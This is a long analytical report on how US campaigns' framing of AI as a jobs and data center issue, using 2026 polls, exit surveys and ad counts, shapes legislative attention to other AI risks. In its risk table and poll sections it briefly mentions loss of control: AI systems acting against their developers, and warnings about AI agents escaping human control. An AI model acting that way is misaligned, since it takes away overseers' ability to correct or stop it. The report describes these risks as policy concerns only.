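# How treating AI as a jobs issue in elections affects which AI risks legislators act on

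## How a public worry about AI becomes a bill

American legislators write bills about several different problems with artificial intelligence (AI), including employers replacing staff with software, biased hiring tools, fake videos of candidates, chatbots that harm children, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the possibility that developers lose the ability to stop a system they have built. A legislature has time for only a few of these in any year, and voters have some say over which. Many people worry about jobs more than any other effect of AI, and candidates have noticed. The jobs frame means presenting AI mainly as a matter of employment, wages or working conditions. It is an open question how campaigning on that frame affects whether legislators act on the other risks, especially security and loss of control, where the worst cases are gravest.

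A public worry about AI can become law through several steps: a candidate turns the worry into a message, a party adopts a position, legislators give the subject some of their time, and somebody introduces a bill, which occasionally becomes law. Political scientists have studied these steps for decades, mostly on subjects far from AI, and one step leads to the next less reliably than a civics textbook suggests.

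### Six kinds of risk

| Risk | What it covers | Remedies a legislator might propose |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Layoffs, lower pay, worse working conditions | Notice of layoffs, retraining |
| Bias | Unequal treatment by AI systems in hiring, lending or policing | Audits, a right to appeal |
| Misinformation | False or fake content, such as a cloned voice of a candidate | Labels, bans on deceptive fakes |
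| Harm to children | Sexual images of minors, chatbots that encourage self-harm | Age checks, duties on chatbot companies |
| Security | Use of AI for serious attacks, such as cyberattacks or weapons development, or theft of the models themselves | Tests for dangerous abilities, protection of the models |
| Loss of control | AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them in ways those people cannot reliably stop | Safety testing, incident reports, power to halt a model |

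These categories can overlap. For example, a hiring filter that rejects older applicants keeps people out of jobs, but it belongs under bias because the wrong is unequal treatment. Fairly ordinary software can cause the first four kinds of harm. Security and loss of control mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### What a frame leaves out

Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue so that a particular problem and remedy stand out. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that a speaker can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the Cold War presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. In the jobs frame, the problem is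 lost pay, the cause is an employer who automates, the wrong is that workers bear the cost, and the remedy is notice, retraining or perhaps a tax.

Entman argued that drawing attention to one aspect of a situation also draws it away from the others. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When people were told that the certain program would save 200, 72 percent chose it. When they were told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome, 22 percent did. A voter who has heard about AI only through layoffs sees a problem that safety tests on new models would not solve. Entman also warned that a frame in a speech or news story may not affect its audience, since people already have ideas of their own.

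### Concern and salience

In a hypothetical case, an insurer in a closely fought Ohio congressional district lays off 400 claims handlers and tells the local newspaper that AI will do their work. A month later, 70 percent of respondents to a phone poll in the district say they are worried about AI's effect on jobs.

That 70 percent measures concern, or how worried people say they are when a pollster asks. Salience is how much weight an issue carries against other issues, for example when people decide how to vote. The pollster raised the subject of AI, but voters get no such prompt on election day. According to the political science site Good Authority, an economic crisis or a hot summer can take an issue off voters' minds for a while even if nothing has eased the original concern. Ohioans can therefore be sincerely worried about AI but vote on grocery prices, in which case their worry drops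 out at the first link between public concern and a bill.

Researchers usually measure salience by asking people to name the "most important problem" facing the country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers combine an issue's importance, meaning the weight a person gives it when judging politicians, with how far current conditions fall short of what that person wants. In his account, people name the issue for which the product of the two is largest.

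An Ohio voter might give inflation a weight of 0.5 and AI layoffs a weight of 0.3, and rate inflation 8 out of 10 as a problem and layoffs 6. Multiplying each weight by its rating gives inflation a score of 4.0 and layoffs 1.8, so inflation is the voter's top concern. If prices then settle and the inflation rating drops to 3, inflation's score falls to 1.5 and layoffs become the top concern, although the voter feels the same about them. A headline could report surging worry about AI because of this change alone.

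Wlezien found in Gallup polls that between 1973 and 2000 Americans named economic problems more often when the economy weakened, and foreign problems more often when dislike of Russia grew. Mentions of the two subjects moved in opposite directions up to 1972 but not in the later period, so one worry can grow without another shrinking, even when a question asks people to choose.

Better wording has not solved the problem. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared answers about the most important "issue" with answers about the most important "problem" and found them nearly the same. Niemi and Bartels, in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, used American surveys from 1979 and 1980 that asked people to rate each issue's importance. They found no sign that people, when judging candidates, gave extra weight to the issues they had rated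 as important.

### From the campaign into office

If the worry does matter in Ohio, the challenger still has to decide whether to campaign on it, and the challenger's party has a view. Issue ownership is a party's reputation for handling an issue better than its rivals. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, Petrocik (1996) argued that candidates stress the issues on which voters already trust their party, to get voters to choose on that basis. In the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, candidates emphasized different problems, and the results followed the problems that voters had in mind. By that logic, a party that voters trust on wages will want to present AI as a wage issue, and one they trust on defense will want to present it as an issue of foreign rivals and cyberattacks. If the challenger's party sees no advantage in campaigning on jobs, it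 will spend its advertising money on something else, and the worry will get no closer to becoming a bill.

A public worry can lead to a bill even if the candidate who campaigned on it loses. *Issue Politics in Congress* (Sulkin, 2005) showed that winners regularly take up the issues their defeated opponents campaigned on, which Sulkin called "issue uptake". In 1992 Senator Bob Graham of Florida won nearly two-thirds of the vote against Bill Grant, who had campaigned on health care, the economy and a balanced budget. In the next term Graham introduced 23 measures on health, more than twice as many as in the term before, and 13 on balancing the budget, more than four times as many. Incumbents do this to protect themselves in the next race, by addressing the weaknesses a challenger pointed out. It seems to help them. Sulkin's *Uptake and Public Policy* (2010) reported that members who do more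 of this tend to face weaker competition and win more votes in the next election.

Sulkin then studied what winning candidates had said in their own television advertisements, as the University of Illinois News Bureau reported in *News flash*. The study covered 391 House winners and 84 Senate winners from the elections of 1998, 2000 and 2002. On 14 of 18 issues, members who had raised the issue were more active on it in office than members who had not. Vague promises predicted activity just as well as detailed plans did, but attacks on an opponent did not predict it. However, in the News Bureau's interview *Do a candidate's promises match their deeds when elected?*, Sulkin explained that introducing or cosponsoring a bill was enough to count as following through, which is a low bar.

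The Ohio incumbent wins narrowly and introduces a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. If the challenger had won by running only attack ads about the insurer, there might be no bill.

### Getting other legislators' attention

A bill also needs attention from legislators who did not write it. Agenda setting is the process by which some problems, and not others, get that attention. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes the usual starting point, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon described three separate streams: problems that officials recognize as needing action, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. An issue gets onto the agenda when the three come together during a short "policy window", often because a persistent advocate has connected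 them.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that attention tends to jump to another problem before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist beforehand, and most windows for passing a policy close unused. The Ohio bill has a problem to address (400 dismissals) and some political pressure behind it (a close race). Its policy is weaker, because an employer can seldom tell an AI layoff from an ordinary one and may not want to.

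Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones started from the fact that governments, like people, can attend to only so much. In the theory that Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) set out in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, communities of specialists handle thousands of subjects at once, out of public view, and policy changes slowly. Occasionally a subject reaches the full Congress and the president, who deal with large questions one or a few at a time. New participants then get involved, people start to describe the subject differently, and policy can change a lot quickly. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of long stability and sudden shifts "punctuated equilibrium".

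Baumgartner and Jones use the example of crime policy in the 1960s, when press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings all increased together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and Jones do not claim to know which of the three increased first, since each fed the others. It would be hard to show that public worry caused an AI law for the same reason.

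Sometimes a sudden, visible incident, called a focusing event, pushes a problem onto the agenda. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rary, does harm or suggests harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time.

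A sudden event that draws attention to a problem, known as a focusing event, does not always lead to a law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) recount in *During Disaster*, but school shootings draw attention and seldom change the law. One reason is that rival groups fill the debate with their own version of the problem to crowd each other out. Problems that develop slowly take a different route to legislation. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 did not fully meet the classic definition of a focusing event, partly because it built up over time and experts had expected something like it.

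Layoffs look more like a problem that builds slowly. The 400 dismissals make the news in Ohio, but the national trend appears in statistics. An AI-run attack that shut down a hospital network would fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event far better, so security risks can reach the agenda without depending on opinion polls.

### How a bill moves or dies

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill. It then goes to a committee, where most bills die because the chair never schedules a vote. If the committee approves it, the bill needs floor time, which the majority party's leaders largely control. Passing the House takes a majority vote. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate open (the filibuster) unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, so most bills need some support from both parties. President Donald Trump pressed Republican senators to scrap that rule so that a voter ID bill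 could pass, as Roll Call reported in *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). The rule was still in place in late November, when RealClearPolitics carried *The Senate Filibuster Hangs By a Thread* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Bills that have not passed when the two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one.

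State legislatures follow a similar path, with a governor in the president's place and generally no 60-vote hurdle. They have less time to pass bills, since many meet for only a few months a year and a few, including Texas, hold regular sessions every other year. A federal law can also override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption.

Legislators need votes from the other party to pass a bill, so how they campaigned can affect their chances. *Outcome Consequential Campaigning* (2024), a study of more than 800 House members, found that those who had used bipartisan language as candidates became more effective lawmakers, and that their advantage was tied to the stages that require coalitions. An Ohio incumbent who blamed the layoffs on the other party has a harder time winning the votes a bill needs from this stage on.

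Suppose a bill on AI and jobs passes the House but fails in the Senate with 54 votes, short of the 60 usually needed to end a filibuster. It would still appear as action on jobs in a count of bills, though not in a count of laws. Baumgartner and colleagues' data contain about 379,000 bills from 1947 to 2000 and 17,044 statutes from 1948 to 2002, or roughly one law for every 22 bills. The two counts measure different things, because a single member can introduce a bill but passing it takes a coalition.

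The same data show how much of the public's influence disappears on the way. Baumgartner and colleagues correlated the share of people naming a subject as the most important problem with the amount of government activity on it, year by year. (A correlation of 1 means that two series move in perfect step, and 0 means no linear relation.) The average across subjects was 0.32 for hearings and 0.30 for bills, but only 0.13 for statutes. Subjects differed a great deal:

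| Subject | Correlation with bills introduced | Correlation with statutes |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Defense and international affairs | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Labor | 0.26 | −0.18 |
| Science and technology | −0.02 | −0.09 |

These figures predate modern AI and don't show causation. They still suggest that the Ohio bill has poor prospects if Congress treats it as labor policy, and somewhat better ones if Congress treats it as economic policy.

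Counts of legislation mislead because Congress often folds the text of a dead bill into a larger one, and a member can introduce the same bill in every Congress for a decade. They also give a passing mention of a risk the same weight as a whole chapter on it. Researchers who read the texts can separate breadth of coverage (the share of governance documents that mention a risk) from depth (the share of those that treat it in detail).

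### Crowding out and spillover

The Ohio bill took up some of Congress's attention regardless of its outcome, and there are two opposite predictions about how that affected action on other AI risks.

Crowding out happens when attention to one risk reduces attention to, or action on, another. Committees have limited time and staff, and legislators who treat AI as a jobs issue look for remedies, such as retraining, that do nothing about a model its own developers cannot stop. If this is right, then as jobs take up more of the AI debate, security risks and loss of control should get fewer hearings and less substantial bills than they otherwise would.

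Spillover occurs when attention to one risk increases attention to, or action on, another. For example, claims handlers angry about AI's effect on their jobs give a member of Congress a reason to learn about AI. As newcomers enter a subject that specialists had kept to themselves, an advocate who has already drafted a safety bill can use the new interest to promote it. If spillover occurs, more attention to jobs should lead to more action on other AI risks. But a rise in both would not prove spillover, because better AI systems could increase concern about every risk at once.

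Both predictions could hold at different stages of the process. A thirty-second advertisement has time for only one worry about AI, but once a committee has hired its first AI specialist, it may well take up another.

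## What voters fear from AI and what decides their votes

In June 2026, 71 percent of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent two years earlier, and 5 percent thought it would lead to more. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 percent. These figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, which reports on a survey of 3,488 adults.

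A second pollster found a faster rise in pessimism about jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70 percent of adults expected advances in AI to decrease the number of job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23. Generation Z was the most pessimistic age group, at 81 percent. White-collar and blue-collar workers hardly differed (71 and 73 percent).

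Most workers expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year before. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026 and got a higher figure, 41 percent, among those who were employed. Its question covered reduced hours as well as lost jobs, which is easier to worry about than becoming obsolete.

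Fear for jobs has kept growing, while general unease about AI has leveled off. In Pew surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed within two points of that since.

### Jobs compared with the other risks

About 8 in 10 Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting the workforce. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports these results from a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told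 the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the killer robots in "Terminator". Respondents could rate every goal as important, so we can't tell from their answers which one they would give up.

Quinnipiac did ask respondents to choose between two kinds of harm, but neither involved jobs. In the second Quinnipiac University Poll titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The first answer roughly corresponds to security risk and the second to loss of control, though "AI being used by humans to do harm" could also make a respondent think of fake videos. In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

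The evidence on misinformation, children and bias is thinner. On misinformation, 38 percent of respondents told Quinnipiac in March that the federal government should ban AI-generated images and audio in political ads, 45 percent wanted disclosure, and 11 percent wanted no regulation. On children, the closest question was about education, where 64 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, up from 54 percent in 2025. Commenting on the results of Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said the public "draws the line" at AI influencing personal outcomes such as jobs, loans and health care. This is the closest evidence on bias, but it is weak because people might object to a machine deciding on their mortgage even if it treated everyone equally.

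None of these questions lists all six risks together, so they don't show which one Americans fear most. Large majorities worry about both jobs and loss of control, and a pollster could probably make either one rank first by changing the wording.

The parties differ more in how strongly people worry about AI than in whether they worry. Labow (2026) reported that 64 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. The 22-point gap between the parties is too large to be sampling error, since AP-NORC (2026) gives margins of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans.

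| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026) | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| Very concerned about AI (same poll) | 49% | 42% | 28% |
| Worried about losing own job or hours to AI, employed people only (Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026) | 50% | 41% | 32% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September 2026) | 76% | – | 54% |

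Leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, amid warnings about AI agents escaping human control. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent at the end of September. The 73 percent figure on human survival dates from after the warnings and may partly be a reaction to them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in October more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people.

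Neither party had a clear lead on AI going into the election. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI. In an AP-NORC poll two weeks later, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), also from late September, 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, and the poll's analyst Tim Malloy said that independents were siding with Democrats on AI. Given these polls, a party strategist in September could have argued for campaigning on AI or for leaving it alone.

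### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won the midterms decisively. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that the winning coalition was united against President Trump but split over which issues matter most. Democrats who had taken a hard line against data centers, large buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services, won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Republicans had long held all three, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

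The AP Voter Poll, the largest survey of the electorate, gives little support for reading those results as a verdict on AI. Of the roughly 80,000 voters it covered in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues.

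Commentators then drew opposite conclusions from the questions on data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) pointed to the majority of voters who had told exit pollsters that data centers were a top issue for them. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, called it an affordability election in which data centers were the part that voters could see. Lundry's comparison of the surveys supplies all but the last row of this table:

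| What voters told pollsters | Share |
|---|---|
| They opposed a data center in their community (NBC and CBS exit polls) | 76% |
| They rated AI and data centers "crucial" or "major" when choosing a candidate for Congress (NBC exit poll) | 56% |
| AI data centers were "crucial" (AP Voter Poll) | about 25% |
| Data centers were the most important issue in their vote (TrueDot, registered voters, October 29) | 3% |
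| AI drove their vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% |

The NBC and AP polls agree more closely than the headlines suggest. NBC's 56 percent combines the 23 percent who said "crucial", which is close to AP's figure, with the 33 percent who said "major". Reason's majority therefore depends on counting people who chose the second-strongest answer. Voters in the NBC poll also gave those two answers readily, with 90 percent rating government corruption "crucial" or "major", 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement.

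TrueDot, a polling firm, tested how much question wording matters by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, then asked the 33 percent who said yes how much. OpenAI paid for the survey and has an interest in data centers looking unimportant to voters, but that can't explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of the same sample. Many people will say an issue mattered a bit unless the pollster first gives them an easy way to say it didn't.

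The 1 percent figure is from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, discussed it at a Newsweek webinar on November 10. He said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

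### How the same voters can give all three answers

Poll respondents can say they are worried about as many issues as they like, but they can name only one as the most important. They can also support government action on every issue without giving anything up. So the Ohioans who worry about AI but vote on grocery prices can, just as sincerely, tell a third pollster that Congress should make AI companies meet safety standards.

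Many voters must both worry about AI and want the government to act on it. Among 100 voters who match the national figures, 80 are concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March), and 86 want AI companies to have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development (Quinnipiac, September). At least 66 must be in both groups, since 80 plus 86 is 166 and there are only 100 people. If 3 of the 100 say AI or data centers decided their vote, which is a generous assumption given Cygnal's result, at least 63 worry about AI, want the government to act on it, and voted mainly on something else. The surveys covered slightly different populations in different months, so 63 is rough, but the errors would have to be huge to change the conclusion.

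Support for a crackdown also shrinks when people have to rank it against other issues. When TrueDot asked what Washington should prioritize in 2027, 10 percent picked data centers, 38 percent the economy, and 27 percent grocery costs. Quinnipiac did mention a tradeoff, slower AI development, when it asked about safety standards, but slower development is hardly a sacrifice to the 64 percent who think AI is developing too fast.

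Legislators can therefore vote for an AI law without annoying many constituents, but they would also lose few votes by ignoring the subject. Voters support action on both layoffs and safety tests, so legislators can't tell from these answers which to start with.

### Why data centers lost nearly every local vote

Few voters called data centers their top issue, but opponents of data centers won local ballot measures by wide margins. Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, counted 41 such measures on November 3, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Lundry's tracker listed 47 measures in 10 states, and the side favoring restrictions won 46. The median winning share was about 77 percent.

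This is consistent with low salience. In a race for Congress, a voter has only one vote to cover data centers, inflation, corruption and a war, while a ballot measure lets residents vote on a data center separately. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters voted to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through months earlier.

The wording on the ballot also mattered. The restricting side averaged 76 percent where the ballot included the words "data center" and 64 percent where it didn't. That side's only defeat, which is hard to read as a vote for AI, came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

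About 260,000 people voted on these measures, and nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. Towns with no dispute over a data center have little reason to hold a vote on one, so the results aren't equivalent to a national referendum. The exit polls are better evidence of how widespread the opposition is. According to Lundry, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data center in their community. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) pointed out that the Republicans who objected still voted mostly for Republicans. Opponents as a whole mostly backed Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research exit poll. Climate Power,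 the advocacy group that publicized the poll, has about as large a stake in that finding as OpenAI has in the opposite one.

Opposition to local AI data centers may have grown during 2026, but it is hard to say by how much. In March, 65 percent of adults told Quinnipiac that they opposed an AI data center in their community. Only 49 percent did in Annenberg's survey, conducted mostly in the weeks just before, but that survey offered a neutral answer, which 30 percent chose. The 76 percent in November came from voters rather than all adults, so part of the increase since March may reflect that difference.

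### Is opposition to data centers about jobs?

Most opposition to data centers seems to be about household bills. In March, Quinnipiac read opponents three possible reasons and let them choose more than one. Electricity costs were chosen by 72 percent, water use by 64 percent and noise by 41 percent. The list left out jobs and distrust of AI, so it can't show how much those contribute. TrueDot's results are more useful here because they include worries about AI itself. Higher electricity bills came first among voters' worries about data centers, at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15 percent each, and water use at 13 percent.

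Lundry cites Consumer Reports findings that about 80 percent of people who have lived in the same home for three years say their electric bill has gone up, and that 1 in 5 Americans have cut back on groceries to pay theirs.

Supporters and critics of local data centers both bring up jobs. When Quinnipiac asked supporters for their reasons, 77 percent chose job creation, more than chose tax revenue or the hope of a technology hub. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups complained of "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Both groups are talking about jobs at the site itself, which have little to do with whether the software running there will replace an accountant in another state.

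People may also object to data centers because they dislike AI and the companies that build it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar, argued that broader anxieties about AI shaped how people saw the buildings, and connected the frustration to a long-standing distrust of technology companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any particular effect of AI than about a world "spinning faster" and out of their control.

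A good part of the opposition to data centers, though, seems to concern living near one. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers nationally, with 40 percent in favor and 40 percent opposed, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. If the buildings were mainly a symbol, people should dislike them almost as much when they are far away. Some of the opposition also concerns who gets to decide. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the facilities themselves.

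On this evidence, opposition to data centers mostly falls outside the jobs frame, which covers employment, wages and working conditions. A candidate who warns that a data center will raise power bills is making an economic argument but not a jobs argument, since a retraining program would not lower anyone's bill. Saying that the center will bring few permanent jobs does use the jobs frame. Counting both arguments under that frame would greatly overstate its success in 2026, because the landslides came mainly from the argument about bills.

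### What the polls cannot show

Even a small share of voters can include a group that cares a great deal about AI. TrueDot's 3 percent is about 59 people, too few to say much about who they are. In a congressional district where 300,000 people vote, 1 percent is 3,000 voters, enough to decide a close race if they all switch, and some of them will also phone the office or knock on doors. Mamo described young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun. A national average showing mild worry doesn't separate voters like them from people who mention AI only because a pollster asked.

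Exit polls also rely on people explaining their own choices. A voter who always planned to vote for the Democrat in Ohio might list data centers as a major factor because the Democrat talked about them. To show that the issue changed the result, a pollster would need to know how respondents would have voted without it.

Polls of voters also don't measure what legislators think voters want, which may be what legislators base their decisions on when they consider a bill. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who lost, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who won, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign that they had noticed public resistance, but acknowledged not having seen either governor's internal polling.

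## How US candidates and parties have framed AI since 2020

Campaigns usually test a message before they pay to air it, so their advertising is a fairly good guide to what candidates think voters want. The main message about AI has changed twice since 2020, when Andrew Yang ran for president on the threat of automation. In 2024 the focus was on fake videos and cloned voices. By 2026 campaigns usually targeted data centers, and layoffs seem to have been a secondary theme.

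### From automation to deepfakes

Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held office, sought the Democratic nomination on a promise to pay every American adult $1,000 a month. He argued that machines had already eliminated millions of factory jobs and would next replace truck drivers and call center workers. His campaign offered the most complete version of the jobs frame, with a problem, a cause and a remedy, but it won few votes, and he dropped out on the night of the New Hampshire primary. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, an essay from October 2025, suggested that Democrats could revive Yang's and Elizabeth Warren's 2020 messages by promising to tax the profits of large technology companies and give the money to young people who can't afford housing and health care.

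In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. According to Tuquero's *‘Not the AI election’* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls days later, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. The fakes had less effect than people had feared. Brookings described an archive with 71 examples of AI use in elections, some of them harmless, such as local campaigns that disclosed using digital tools to make their ads. The archive surely missed some cases, since it includes only those that somebody noticed.

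Deepfakes threaten the candidates themselves, which probably helps explain why officials acted so fast when hardly anybody had won an election on the subject. Concern then faded even as campaigns used AI more. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that campaigns spent that amount in the 2026 cycle, after spending almost nothing in the previous one, and that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Candidates may choose their AI message based more on whether they can use a problem against an opponent than on how common the problem is. Deepfakes are hard to use this way when both parties make their own ads with AI.

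### Power bills first, then jobs

Power bills are much easier to use against an opponent. The Democrats elected governor in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025 had promised to protect households from electricity prices that data centers were driving up (Niquette and Cook, *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried*, 2025). Abigail Spanberger of Virginia wanted data centers to "pay their fair share". GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* suggested that other Democrats could do the same, and Governor Kathy Hochul of New York was already campaigning on higher taxes for data centers.

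Local arguments over data centers were also partly about jobs. The mayor of Lordstown, Ohio, said that four council races in 2025 had depended on whether candidates opposed data centers. One developer there expected to employ 1,600 people at the peak of construction and 120 afterward. The council president thought 120 jobs were too few for so much industrial land.

Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media in early 2026 that AI would be "background music" in the midterms. He expected it to make voters more anxious about the economy without taking over the campaign. He seems to have been about right on jobs, but he underestimated how much data centers would matter.

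### What the advertising counts include

At least three organizations counted ads on these subjects in 2026. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports spending totals from the tracking firm AdImpact. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the results of the strategy firm Absecon Group's search for digital ads on Meta's and Google's platforms. For *The AI Election* (2026), staff at the advocacy group Tech Oversight searched broadcast captions and online ad libraries for a list of terms.

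| Who counted | What they counted | Total | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdImpact | Spending on data center ads in the general election | $173 million | Democrats $140 million, Republicans $28 million, independents $5 million |
| Absecon Group | Campaigns at any level with digital ads mentioning data centers | 717 campaigns | Democrats 342, Republicans 236, others 58 |
| Tech Oversight | Races for Congress and governor with ads on "tech accountability", July 1 to October 30 | 136 races | 125 Democratic campaigns, 28 Republican |

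None of these counts can show how common the jobs frame was, because nobody searched for it. Tech Oversight's search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety", but nothing about work or layoffs. An ad warning nurses that software will replace them would appear in any of the three counts only if it also mentioned a data center or a tech giant. The counts also leave out speeches and candidates' websites, where candidates have room to raise more than one concern.

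On data centers the results are lopsided. AdImpact could not identify a single commercial that made an openly positive case for them. In Absecon's data, 10 campaigns defended data centers, while 636 criticized them or wanted more regulation. (Absecon's party figures also add up to 636, so they probably describe the critics and not all 717 campaigns.)

Democrats outspent Republicans five to one in AdImpact's figures, but Absecon found only about three Democratic campaigns for every two Republican ones. The gap is probably smaller in Absecon's figures because they include races for county commissions and city councils. Most of the campaigns Absecon counted spent less than $500 on these ads. A Republican running for county commissioner can attack a data center without contradicting the president on television.

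Even so, data center ads were a small part of political advertising. AdImpact's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* put them at 0.25 percent of issue-tagged spending by the end of August. The $173 million that followed is about 1.6 percent of the $11 billion that *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives for political advertising in the whole cycle. About $95 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, so how often voters saw these ads may have varied widely by state.

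### Democrats between job guarantees and training

Some progressives did campaign on displacement. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator seeking the nomination for US Senate, raised job losses along with data centers, children's safety online and AI-driven pricing. In NOTUS's *Progressives Bet AI Anxiety Will Win Them Elections*, she described people as "incredibly anxious about what this technology means" and said her party had to show it would fight for them against the technology companies around President Trump. Her primary opponent Abdul El-Sayed included job guarantees in his data center platform. The Working Families Party, a small left-wing party that mostly backs Democrats, went further and called for a federal program to guarantee jobs to people displaced by AI. Amirah Sequeira, its director of federal affairs, considered this the issue to win back the working class with.

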